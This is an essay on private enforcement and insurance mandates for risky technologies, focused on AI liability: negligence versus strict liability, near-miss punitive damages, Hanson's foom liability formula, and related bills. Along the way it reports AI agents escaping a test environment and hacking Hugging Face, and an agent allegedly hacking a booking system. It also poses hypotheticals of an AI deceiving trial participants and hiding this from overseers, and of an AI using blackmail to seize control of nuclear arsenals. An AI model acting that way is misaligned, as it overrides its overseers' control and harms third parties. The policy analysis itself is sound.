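# Private enforcement and insurance mandates as ways to restrain risky technologies

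## Why a state might leave enforcement to private parties

Private enforcement is the detection, prosecution or prevention of legal violations by people other than state officials, who act to earn money or to avoid paying it. Examples include a patient who sues a careless hospital, an insurer that refuses to cover a factory until the owner fits sprinklers, and an employee who reports a fraud for a share of the fine. The practice is very common in the United States. Researchers writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, counted more than 3,500 provisions in state law alone that let private parties sue over a violation, on subjects as minor as grave-digging and veterinary care, and put the upper bound at around 10,000. More recent proposals would use private enforcement to restrain technologies that could cause very large accidents, including advanced artificial intelligence.

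Suppose a legislature bans experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and three hundred laboratories own the equipment to do them. The health ministry has six inspectors, perhaps two of whom could read a research protocol and tell a banned experiment from ordinary vaccine research. Even if the ban is clear and the penalty is high, almost everyone who would recognise a violation works outside the state.

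The United States took a step towards this position in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026) bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", roughly, work that makes a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat and that could do serious damage to society. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health, called it the first explicit prohibition of such research. The policy relies on researchers to do much of the detecting. Scientists who apply for federal money attest in writing whether their project is of the dangerous kind, their institution certifies the answer, and the funding agency checks it. An independent review board may also audit, at random,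 up to 25% of the negative answers each year. Researchers who fail to recognise and report dangerous work can lose their current grants and any chance of new ones for up to five years. That threat does little to deter a laboratory that takes no federal money, and the U.S. Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require a new statute.

Even this policy leaves some room for private enforcement. The executive order behind it, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), requires agencies to state in every life-science grant that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The word comes from the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. Private informers can sue under the act for a share of the money they recover, so a technician who knows that the laboratory's certificate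 is false may have a case. Lawyers already warn institutions about this. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* lists possible liability under the act alongside the loss of funding.

### When a penalty deters

The risk that a laboratory creates for its neighbours is an externality, meaning that it falls on people who had no part in the decision. The laboratory gets the publications and patents, but if a virus escapes, it infects strangers. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) treated crimes as one class of activities with harmful externalities. He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources elsewhere.

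The deterrence condition follows from that assumption. If *p* is the chance that the state catches and punishes a violator, *F* the penalty and *g* the gain from the violation, then the penalty deters when

*p* × *F* > *g*.

In the simplest case in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974), a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters an offender as much as a certain $100 fine. If a laboratory expects to make $2 million from a banned project and inspectors catch one violation in twenty, the fine must exceed $40 million to deter it. If they caught one in four, a fine of just over $8 million would be enough.

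A state can in principle save on inspectors' salaries by raising the fine instead, but fines have limits. The laboratory may not have $40 million. Very heavy penalties for small offences also leave offenders with no reason to avoid larger ones. In Stigler's example, a thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars might as well steal $5,000. Becker adds that people with experience of the courts generally think the chance of conviction affects behaviour more than the severity of the sentence does, though no prominent theory of crime at the time could explain why. Most private enforcement is meant to raise *p* without hiring more officials. Compulsory insurance and bonds work partly on *F*, by making sure that someone can pay it.

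Errors weaken deterrence, and inspectors who do not understand the research will make more of them. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) show in *law, public enforcement of* that wrongful convictions reduce deterrence as much as wrongful acquittals do, because a laboratory that may be fined even when it behaves well has less to lose by behaving badly. Suppose inspectors investigate 5 percent of laboratories, whether guilty or innocent, and then clear a fifth of the guilty ones they investigate and condemn a tenth of the innocent ones. A violation then adds only 3.5 percentage points (0.05 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.1)) to a laboratory's chance of paying the fine, and the fine needed to deter it rises from $40 million to about $57 million.

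So far the aim has been to stop the act altogether, but economists often aim instead to make people pay for the harm they do and leave the choice to them. Polinsky and Shavell therefore set the fine at the harm divided by the chance of detection. Suppose the banned experiment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an outbreak that would cost $10 billion. The expected harm is $10 million, and at a detection rate of one in twenty the fine is $200 million, so a laboratory that runs the experiment would pay $10 million on average. A laboratory with $2 million to gain would give up the project. One with $15 million to gain would go ahead, and on this theory it should, because its gain exceeds the expected harm. A legislature that has banned the work presumably wants to stop that laboratory too.

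In this example, the penalty could apply to either the experiment or the outbreak. If detection were certain, a $10 million fine for each experiment would deter as well as a $10 billion penalty after an outbreak, and many more laboratories could pay it. But someone has to estimate the one-in-a-thousand chance of an outbreak before setting the fine, whereas a court can count the losses after an outbreak. Polinsky and Shavell consider both approaches sound in principle and say the choice depends on circumstances such as how much the violators own and how easy the dangerous act is to observe.

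### Terms from liability law and insurance

When people sue over an accident, courts apply one of two main rules. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants strict liability for advanced AI, illustrates the difference in *Your AI Breaks It?*. If a driver runs someone over in an SUV, the court considers whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or the driver needed so large a vehicle. Someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger pays for any resulting injuries even after taking every sensible precaution, because American courts class these activities as abnormally dangerous.

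Strict liability mainly requires a court to establish the harm and who caused it, while negligence also requires it to work out what proper care would have been and whether the defendant took it. The two rules also have different effects on how much of a risky activity people undertake. Polinsky and Shavell point out that under negligence, careful drivers do not pay for the accidents they cause, so they have no reason to drive fewer miles. For hazardous research, the amount of activity may matter more than the standard of care, because the safest choice with some experiments is not to do them.

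Both rules fail against a judgment-proof party, one whose assets are smaller than the damages or fines it could owe, because amounts it cannot pay do not deter it. Weil observes that a company already facing bankruptcy over one catastrophe has no financial reason to care whether the catastrophe gets worse.

Liability insurance is the usual remedy. The insured firm pays a premium, and the insurer pays the firm's damages up to the policy limit. If the limit is $50 million, the insurer owes no more than that, even when the damages reach a billion. An insurance mandate is a law that requires anyone doing an activity to carry a minimum amount of this cover. Insurance also creates moral hazard, which means that people have less incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. An insurer can counter this by inspecting its clients or charging the careless ones more. The evidence is mixed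 on whether insurers do so well enough to make an activity safer.

### Four jobs in any enforcement system

Enforcing a rule requires four jobs: defining the violation and its penalty, detecting violations (which here includes gathering the proof and bringing the case), deciding whether the accused party committed the violation, and collecting the payment. In a purely public system officials do all four, but a state can hand over one job to private parties and keep the rest.

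A state can leave enforcement to private parties through lawsuits, insurance mandates and several other arrangements. Under a surety bond, a third party (the surety) pays the state if a firm fails in some duty, then reclaims the money from the firm. Private certifiers inspect firms for a fee and vouch for them. Bounties go to people who prove someone else's violation to a court or agency. Fine-insured bounties, a scheme of the economist Robin Hanson, combine bounties with compulsory insurance against fines. According to Extinction Bounties' *Intellectual History of Fine-Insured Bounties*, a history written by advocates of the idea, the state still sets fines and judges guilt.

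| Scheme | Defining the violation | Detecting it | Deciding the case | Collecting payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | State | Private: victims and their lawyers | State | Private: the winning plaintiff, with court orders |
| Insurance mandates | Shared: insurers add conditions to the state's rules | Shared: insurers inspect clients | State | Private: the insurer pays, up to the policy limit |
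| Bonds | State | Mostly state; sureties vet firms beforehand | State | Private: the surety pays, then pursues the firm |
| Private certifiers | Shared: the state sets goals, certifiers choose tests | Private: certifiers | Shared: certifiers pass or fail firms, the state licenses certifiers | State |
| Bounties | State | Private: informers, who sometimes also prosecute | State | State, which pays the informer a share |
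| Fine-insured bounties | State | Private: bounty hunters | State | Private: the offender's insurer pays |

The main argument for private enforcement is that private parties are often better placed than an agency to notice violations, especially those that affect them directly (Stephenson 2005, *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*). Detection is therefore the part of enforcement that is easiest to leave to them. But how much they know depends on the offence. Polinsky and Shavell note that accident victims tend to know who injured them, so accident law can rely on private suits. Victims of many environmental and safety offences don't know whom to sue, so the state has to investigate. Secret research seems to fall into this second group, although colleagues and suppliers may know who is responsible even when the victims do not.

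Supporters also claim that private enforcement depends less on officials, who may enforce too little because of political pressure, lobbying or laziness. A private suit can go ahead without them. Stephenson cites research by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, who found that lobbying spending by nuclear power companies made the Nuclear Regulatory Commission significantly less likely to take enforcement action. Even honest agencies may lack a good measure of their own work. Stigler mentions the Federal Trade Commission, which could report that it had inspected 12,625 plants in a year to check fur and textile labels but could not tell whether that was too many or too few. Hanson (1998), in *private enforcement of public laws*, reports an argument by the economists Hay and Shleifer that Russia should rely mostly on private enforcement for the time being because its officials enforced the law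 so badly. Hay and Shleifer still saw public enforcement as the ultimate goal.

One worry is that profit distorts enforcement. People who sue for money do not bear the full burden of the court time they use or the disruption they cause, and some bring baseless suits in the hope that the defendant will pay to settle. Stephenson adds that legislatures often make rules too broad on purpose and trust officials not to apply them to harmless cases, but private enforcers who earn money from each case have no reason to show the same restraint. A definition as broad as that of dangerous gain-of-function research would give them many harmless cases to sue over.

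The other worry is that private enforcement gives power to unelected plaintiffs, who don't answer to voters even indirectly, as American prosecutors do through the president and Congress. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed an informer's suit under the False Claims Act, ruling that the act let private individuals exercise executive authority without accountability to the president, according to Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Hears Oral Argument In Landmark Constitutional Challenge*. An appeals court reversed the ruling on September 1, 2026, though National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* notes that it sent two other constitutional objections back to the lower court. Some scholars think private suits can strengthen democracy. *The Promise and Perils of Private Enforcement*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, defends them where they even out imbalances of power or let the public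 contribute what it knows from experience.

All of these schemes depend on the state's force. If a losing defendant refuses to pay, a court officer has to seize the money, and an insurance mandate binds firms only if the state stops or punishes those that operate without cover. Even Hanson, who would replace almost every other punishment with an insured fine, would still allow prison for people who fail to insure themselves.

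## Lawsuits, and damages for disasters that nearly happened

Lawsuits require fewer new institutions than any other form of private enforcement, because the courts already exist. Most suits over accidents fall under tort law, which covers nearly every civil wrong except breach of contract, from car crashes to medical malpractice. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil describes how a case against an AI company would work. Whoever suffered the harm may sue. If one company trained the model, a second adapted it and a third sold it, the victim could sue all three. In most American states, the victim could also collect the full damages from any one of them, and that company would then have to recover the others' shares itself. The judge decides questions of law, such as whether strict liability applies, and the jury decides questions of fact, such as whether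 the company was careful and how much it owes.

Lawsuits, like fines, deter companies through their expected cost. A company will buy a safeguard that saves it more in expected damages than it costs, even if no inspector orders it to. Lawyers also have their own reasons to look for cases. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several suits against AI providers, suggests in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general" while Washington is deadlocked.

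### What negligence leaves out

In the United States, the injured person will usually have to prove negligence. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to apply strict liability to AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. To prove negligence, the plaintiff has to identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take and that would have prevented the injury. Weil writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that, under current law, not building or releasing the system does not count as such a precaution.

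Suppose a developer runs all the standard safety tests on a new model, and a criminal then uses prompts to get around its safeguards and run an enormous internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

Suppose a company that takes the standard precautions still has a 2 percent chance of causing a $1 billion accident, an expected loss of $20 million. A new safety technique costing $5 million would halve that chance. Under negligence, the company pays nothing if the accident happens, so it has no financial reason to buy the technique. Under strict liability, the technique would reduce its expected damages by $10 million. The difference between the two rules matters more for AI than for driving, because nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system reliably safe, and standard precautions may leave most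 of the risk in place.

Negligence law still gives companies some reason to be careful. Calo expects it to push them towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault without looking inside the system, for instance when a self-driving car runs a red light. But running a red light breaks a well-known rule, and there are few settled rules yet for training or monitoring a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems).

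An incident in July 2026 revived the case for strict liability. During testing, OpenAI models broke out of an offline environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposed that courts treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous, like dynamite. Porcaro admits the argument isn't certain to win. Courts have traditionally reserved that category for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, and the models took data from Hugging Face, mostly answers to a hacking benchmark.

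### Charging for the catastrophe in advance

Strict liability does not help when nobody can collect damages. Human extinction would leave no plaintiffs or courts, and a disaster far short of extinction could also shut the courts down. Even with working courts, insurance would cover only a small part of the damages from a large disaster. Weil told AXRP that the largest insurance policies pay about $10 billion, which covers a thousand deaths at $10 million per life, roughly the figure American regulators use. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate.

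Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, while they still have money and the courts are still open. Courts can already award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the victim's actual loss. He would have them do so in near misses, cases where an AI system did limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe.

Suppose a company lets AI agents run experiments with little supervision. The practice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an uncollectable loss of $1 trillion, so the expected loss is $100 million. It also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a near miss. For the company to bear the $100 million, each near miss must carry $10 billion in punitive damages, since 1 percent of $10 billion is $100 million. In general, if *p* is the chance of the catastrophe, *L* the loss and *q* the chance of a near miss,

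punitive damages = *p* × *L* ÷ *q*.

If proper supervision would remove the danger for $60 million, the company now has a reason to pay for it.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives a different example. An AI system running a clinical trial cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion, and awards each participant an extra $20 million. This award is not divided by *q*, so it makes the company bear the whole risk only if the deployment was nearly certain to end in such a lawsuit. If the chance was one in ten, the company could expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the jury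 would have to award ten times as much to make up the difference. In the interview, Weil does speak of spreading the charge across the cases in which victims can collect, which would allow for this.

### What has to hold for near-miss damages to work

Weil's scheme works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. In the example, there are a hundred near misses for every catastrophe, and the damages for each are $10 billion, right at the limit of what insurers now cover. If there were a thousand, each would cost a manageable $1 billion, but if there were only ten, each would cost $100 billion, which hardly any company could pay. Weil accepts this condition, though he sees no strong reason to expect near misses to be rare.

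Punitive damages for near misses also reduce the risk of catastrophe only if the two share a cause. A company could train its models to avoid the small, visible deceptions that lead to lawsuits but do nothing about the larger danger. The near misses would then stop, and so would the damages. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes this and proposes that punitive damages apply only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk, which the jury would also have to estimate.

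Courts must be able to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Weil imagines experts for each side testifying about what the company should have believed when it released the system, with the way it failed as new evidence. The Hugging Face attack shows how much the estimate would depend on interpretation. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* points out that the whole field has a new problem if the agents escaped by themselves, but that one company made one mistake if an engineer set up the test environment badly. A jury that believed the first account could reasonably put the chance of a future catastrophe a hundred times higher than a jury that believed the second.

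Weil isn't very worried about such errors, because companies respond to what they expect to pay, and high and low guesses should cancel out as long as juries have no consistent bias. But they don't cancel out when a company can't pay the higher awards. A company worth $20 billion can pay a $5 billion award in full but at most $20 billion of a $50 billion award, so on average it pays too little.

His better reply is that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk, and a regulator has to make that estimate earlier than a jury, with less evidence. This argument is strong against a regulator who has to balance costs and benefits closely, but weaker against a ban, because a legislature can decide that a risk is too high without knowing whether it is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

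Existing law is another obstacle. American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could seldom prove in AI cases. Constitutional limits also make judges wary of punitive awards many times larger than the compensatory damages, and in the clinical-trial example the ratio is 200 to 1. No court has based punitive damages on injuries that did not happen. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change these doctrines but that legislation is more likely to do so, partly because a statute can announce the rule before the first accident. He would also require insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

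### Hanson's formula

Robin Hanson's version doesn't require the jury to estimate the odds. "Foom" is slang for a scenario where an AI set to improve itself finds some huge, secret innovation and becomes enormously more capable in a short time. Its values change without its owners noticing, and it escapes their control and kills everyone. In the blog post *Foom Liability*, Hanson says he worries about this less than some people do, but wants a policy that would help a lot if the risk is high and do little harm if it is low. Because so many specific things must go wrong in this scenario, he expects many more cases in which only some of them do, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails.

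For certain harms caused through AI, he would apply strict liability, require insurance and set the damages at

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*.

*H* is the harm to the victims. *M* is a fixed amount above zero, and *F* is a multiplier above one; the legislature would choose both. *N* is how many of these eight conditions helped to cause the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
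- it had a wide scope of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from people other than its owners

In the Hugging Face attack, the models acted as agents and took other people's data. If a court also found that their wide scope and OpenAI's poor monitoring contributed, *N* would be 4. If the victims lost $9 million and the legislature had set *M* at $1 million and *F* at 3, OpenAI would owe $10 million × 3⁴, or $810 million. A finding of intentional deception would triple that to $2.43 billion. With all eight conditions, the bill would be about $66 billion.

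Juries can judge whether an AI deceived someone more easily than they can judge whether it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending civilisation. But this simple approach is crude. It gives every condition the same weight, although an AI that fights its owners for control seems a much worse sign than one with a wide scope of tasks. By 2026 the second and third conditions also describe most commercial AI agents, so they no longer distinguish alarming cases from ordinary ones. Axios reports that an Australian user asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and that it allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class. With the same *M* and *F*, those two conditions alone would make the missed class cost $9 million. A legislature would need to set a much smaller *M* or require a minimum level of harm.

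In 2024 Hanson added that victims should keep only part of the money and that the rest should go to "a much more diffuse recipient". Otherwise someone who could collect 81 times a loss might welcome the accident, or stage it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, said he could see the scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

The blogger Peter McCluskey at first thought foom liability would be close to a total ban on advanced AI. He later backed it as a modest improvement on any pause or ban that governments were likely to adopt, and suggested that the most ambitious laboratories should have to insure against roughly $10 billion to $100 billion in damages. He argued that whoever has to pay will study the risks more carefully than politicians or industry committees do. He thought the policy could influence overconfident laboratories that would ignore talk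 of extinction but respond to the cost of a medium-sized accident. He considered a leaky ban the most likely result, at 55 percent, because it is hard to define which software is dangerous enough to need insurance. He gave the policy a 5 percent chance of an important safety benefit, which he considered a lot given the stakes.

In Hanson's proposal, a "near miss" is a case with a real victim. Someone loses money or gets hurt and sues in the ordinary way, and the formula only increases the award. This is the reply to readers who objected that liability requires harm, not just risk, and that an AI that nearly causes a disaster may have hurt nobody.

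This answers the objection for such cases, but it leaves out near misses with no victim. McCluskey imagined an AI that uses hacking and blackmail to gain apparent control of several nuclear arsenals before its owners shut it down, without clear harm to anyone innocent. He guessed that a penalty of around $10 billion would be about right, but no private plaintiff could claim it, so the state would have to bring the case.

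California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, though for much smaller penalties. The state filed the suit on November 16, 2026, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. It seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, along with court orders and any profits from the misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint describes more than 80 occasions when OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

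### Bills that widen liability and bills that limit it

California's SB 1047 would have imposed safety and testing duties on the developers of large models. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and that the state enacted SB 53, a law centred on transparency, the following year. During the debate over SB 1047, the AI company Anthropic asked legislators to rely on deterrence, with companies paying for catastrophes that happened if their safety plans fell short of best practice. Weil replied that nobody can collect damages after the worst catastrophes, and that best practice may not be good enough while basic problems in AI safety remain unsolved.

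The main bill in Congress on victims' rights to sue is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would give individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General a federal right to sue over defective AI systems, even for harm from before the law passed, as Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* explains. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill only as introduced at the end of August 2026.

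More proposals followed the Hugging Face attack. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan released a draft in October 2026 that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced a bill that still uses a negligence standard, making developers liable for hacking by their agents if the developers had reason to know the agents could hack and failed to take reasonable safeguards (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) relays a Reuters report that they are preparing legislation on company liability.

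Two state-level proposals from 2026 would set almost opposite rules for disasters of about the same size. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets out a model state bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that works on extreme risks from technology. The bill would make frontier AI developers strictly liable when a model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does $1 billion of property damage. Victims could sue without proving a defect, and a developer that released its model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it) would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

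The thresholds leave gaps for both smaller and very large harms. Strict liability does not apply if an AI injures forty people, even in a way that might have injured forty thousand. If an AI kills a million people, the developer cannot pay the damages. A companion bill, Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, covers smaller harms but requires the plaintiff to show that the model was defective. The bill would make this easier to prove by requiring developers to keep test results and logs for six years and allowing a court to hold missing records against them.

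Illinois's SB 3444 would instead have shielded developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure 100 people or do $1 billion of damage, unless they caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol before release. The bill's text, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would also have let a developer with such a protocol qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models. A developer that qualified would have owed nothing for a catastrophe it caused through carelessness, though ordinary law would still have applied to smaller accidents.

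OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). In July, Illinois enacted a different law, SB 315, which requires independent safety audits. SB 315 contains no liability shield, but it also gives victims no new right to sue. Only state officials will enforce it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

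The European Union has gone furthest in letting victims sue without proving fault. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software and AI systems placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if a company refuses, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

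National governments have been slow to pass laws putting the directive into effect. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that only Hungary had done so by June. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on December 4 that Ireland had not published a draft, though its government still expected to meet the deadline. The European Commission withdrew a separate directive on AI liability in 2025. The product directive compensates for damage that has occurred, and only natural persons can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it.

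## Compulsory insurance for firms that could not pay

Strict liability does little to deter a firm that cannot pay the damages. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility can lose no more than it owns. It may therefore build a plant it shouldn't, and then spend too little on running it safely.

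Suppose a firm has $10 billion in assets, and its work carries a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. For $200 million a year, it could cut that chance to 0.5 percent. The precaution would reduce society's expected loss by $500 million a year (0.5 percent of $100 billion), so the firm ought to buy it. But the firm can lose only its $10 billion, so the precaution is worth just $50 million a year to the firm, and it doesn't buy it.

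A negligence rule gives the firm a stronger incentive here than strict liability does. If courts treat the precaution as reasonable care, a firm that takes it owes nothing after an accident, so it saves its whole expected liability of $100 million instead of half. That saving is still less than the precaution's $200 million cost. The firm would need more than $20 billion in assets for the precaution to be worth buying under negligence, and more than $40 billion under strict liability.

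The firm also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell shows that such a firm buys no cover if it cares only about its average outcome, and that even a cautious firm buys none if its assets are low enough. The usual remedy is to make cover compulsory.

### How cover changes the firm's decision

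Suppose the state requires the firm to insure, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. After an accident, the insurer pays up to the policy limit, and the firm pays what it can of the rest. The table shows what the precaution is then worth to the firm each year, before subtracting its $200 million cost.

| Compulsory cover | Premium without the precaution | Premium with it, if the insurer can see it | Value to the firm if the insurer can see it | Value to the firm if the insurer cannot |
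|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $50 million | $50 million |
| $30 billion | $300 million | $150 million | $198 million | $48.5 million |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $250 million | $296 million | $47.5 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million | Nothing |

With $30 billion of cover, the precaution cuts the premium by $150 million. It also makes the firm less likely to lose its own assets, which is worth another $48 million to the firm. The total is slightly less than the precaution costs, so the firm still doesn't take it, but it would with $50 billion of cover.

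Full cover matters for more expensive precautions. If this one cost $400 million, it would still be worthwhile for society, but the firm would buy it only with more than about $70 billion of cover.

All this depends on whether the insurer can tell if the firm has taken the precaution. If it cannot, it charges the same premium either way, and a fully insured firm gains nothing by being careful. The firm would skip even a $40 million precaution that it would have bought without insurance. A partly insured firm can still lose whatever it has left after paying the premium, so its incentive to be careful shrinks only a little. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, calls this smaller effect "premium-related moral hazard".

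Insurers can easily check whether a client has installed a safety device, but they find it harder to know how well a utility trains its reactor operators. The Soviet Union barred liability insurance altogether, apparently because officials feared that insured people would stop being careful.

Even an insurer that knows nothing about a firm's precautions can affect whether the firm takes on a project. Without insurance, the firm expects to lose $100 million a year to accidents, so it would accept a project that earns $600 million. If it had to buy full cover for $1 billion a year, it would turn the project down.

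*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) relies partly on this effect in the case of AI. Cristian Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research. He accepts that insurers will struggle to compare how careful developers are. But they can base premiums on the scale of a company's operations and the industries that use its products. He thinks even such crude prices could restrain companies that release products too quickly in a race for market share.

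A state could instead admit only firms with large assets of their own. In one of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident with losses of 100, however careful people are, so the expected harm is 10. Some people would gain 5 from the activity and others 15, and only those who would gain 15 should take part. If the state requires assets of 50, the people who would gain 5 have no reason to take part, because they would expect to pay at least 5 in damages. But the rule also excludes anyone who would gain 15 and owns less than 50. Under compulsory full insurance, those people could take part if they could pay the premium of 10.

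In Shavell's model, the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset requirement if insurers can see how much care policyholders take. If they can't, either may do better, because an asset requirement leaves people with their own money at stake.

### What a mandate has to specify

Compulsory insurance works only if the insured firm is liable for damages. In 2025 a California working group on frontier AI suggested in a draft report that encouraging insurance might make companies bear more of the costs they impose on society. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, replied that premiums stop tracking risk when companies are not liable for the harm they cause. A liability shield like the one Illinois considered could have let a careless developer buy catastrophe cover very cheaply, because its insurer would rarely have had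 to pay.

The legislature also has to decide who must insure. Firms can sometimes put assets out of the reach of courts, for example by moving dangerous work into a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. If the duty to insure applied to whoever does the work, the subsidiary would have to insure. Shavell also discusses making parent companies or lenders liable for the damage, which puts more assets at risk and gives them a reason to insist on precautions.

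The law must then say which harms the policy covers and for how long. Some policies cover any accident that happens during the policy year, even if the victim sues decades later. Others cover only claims made while the policy is in force. Insurers came to fear the first, older kind after people who breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s brought costly mass lawsuits decades later. But if a mandate accepts the second kind, a developer could stop paying premiums after withdrawing a model and have no cover when the harm appears.

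If the minimum coverage is low, the mandate may not change the firm's decision, as the table shows. Shavell finds that the minimum should never exceed the possible harm, since the firm would then spend too much on precautions or give up worthwhile work. Permitted exclusions matter just as much as the minimum, because a $50 billion policy that excludes attacks on power grids gives a developer no reason to prevent such attacks.

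The insurer must also be able to pay. An insurer with $1 billion in capital that sells $50 billion of cover is itself judgment-proof and can undercut more cautious competitors because it will never pay most of a large claim. A mandate can require insurers to hold a minimum financial-strength rating from an agency such as AM Best.

Finally, the penalty for going uninsured has to exceed what the firm saves. In the worked example, full cover and the precaution together cost $700 million a year, while an uninsured firm that skips the precaution expects to lose only $100 million. Breaking the law saves it $600 million a year, so a fine of $1 million a day would not deter it even if inspectors always caught it. A firm that cannot pay damages may not be able to pay a much larger fine either. Officials would do better to stop the work until the firm produces a valid policy, because checking a policy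 is easier than judging a research protocol.

### Two mandates for frontier AI

Trout compares a mandate that he thinks would achieve little with one that he recommends.

| Choice | Broad, shallow and permissive | Narrow, deep and restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers, and companies that deploy their models | The few developers at the frontier |
| Harms | A wide range, including small and frequent accidents | Named catastrophic risks |
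| Minimum limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many | None for such harms as infrastructure failure or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons |
| Insurers | Any, including captives | Only highly rated insurers, and no captives owned by a single firm |

Trout expects several insurers to compete for the new business under the broad mandate. They would probably spend little on studying the risk beforehand, because a few losses on small policies would not ruin them. Some would set prices too low to win customers and collect data on claims. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed it. Because they would cover many small clients, they would also have less reason to examine any one closely.

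One claim on a $2 billion policy could badly hurt the insurer, so it would have to study how an accident might happen instead of waiting for claims to accumulate. Trout's industry contacts told him that policies above about $100 million already get much more attention than smaller ones.

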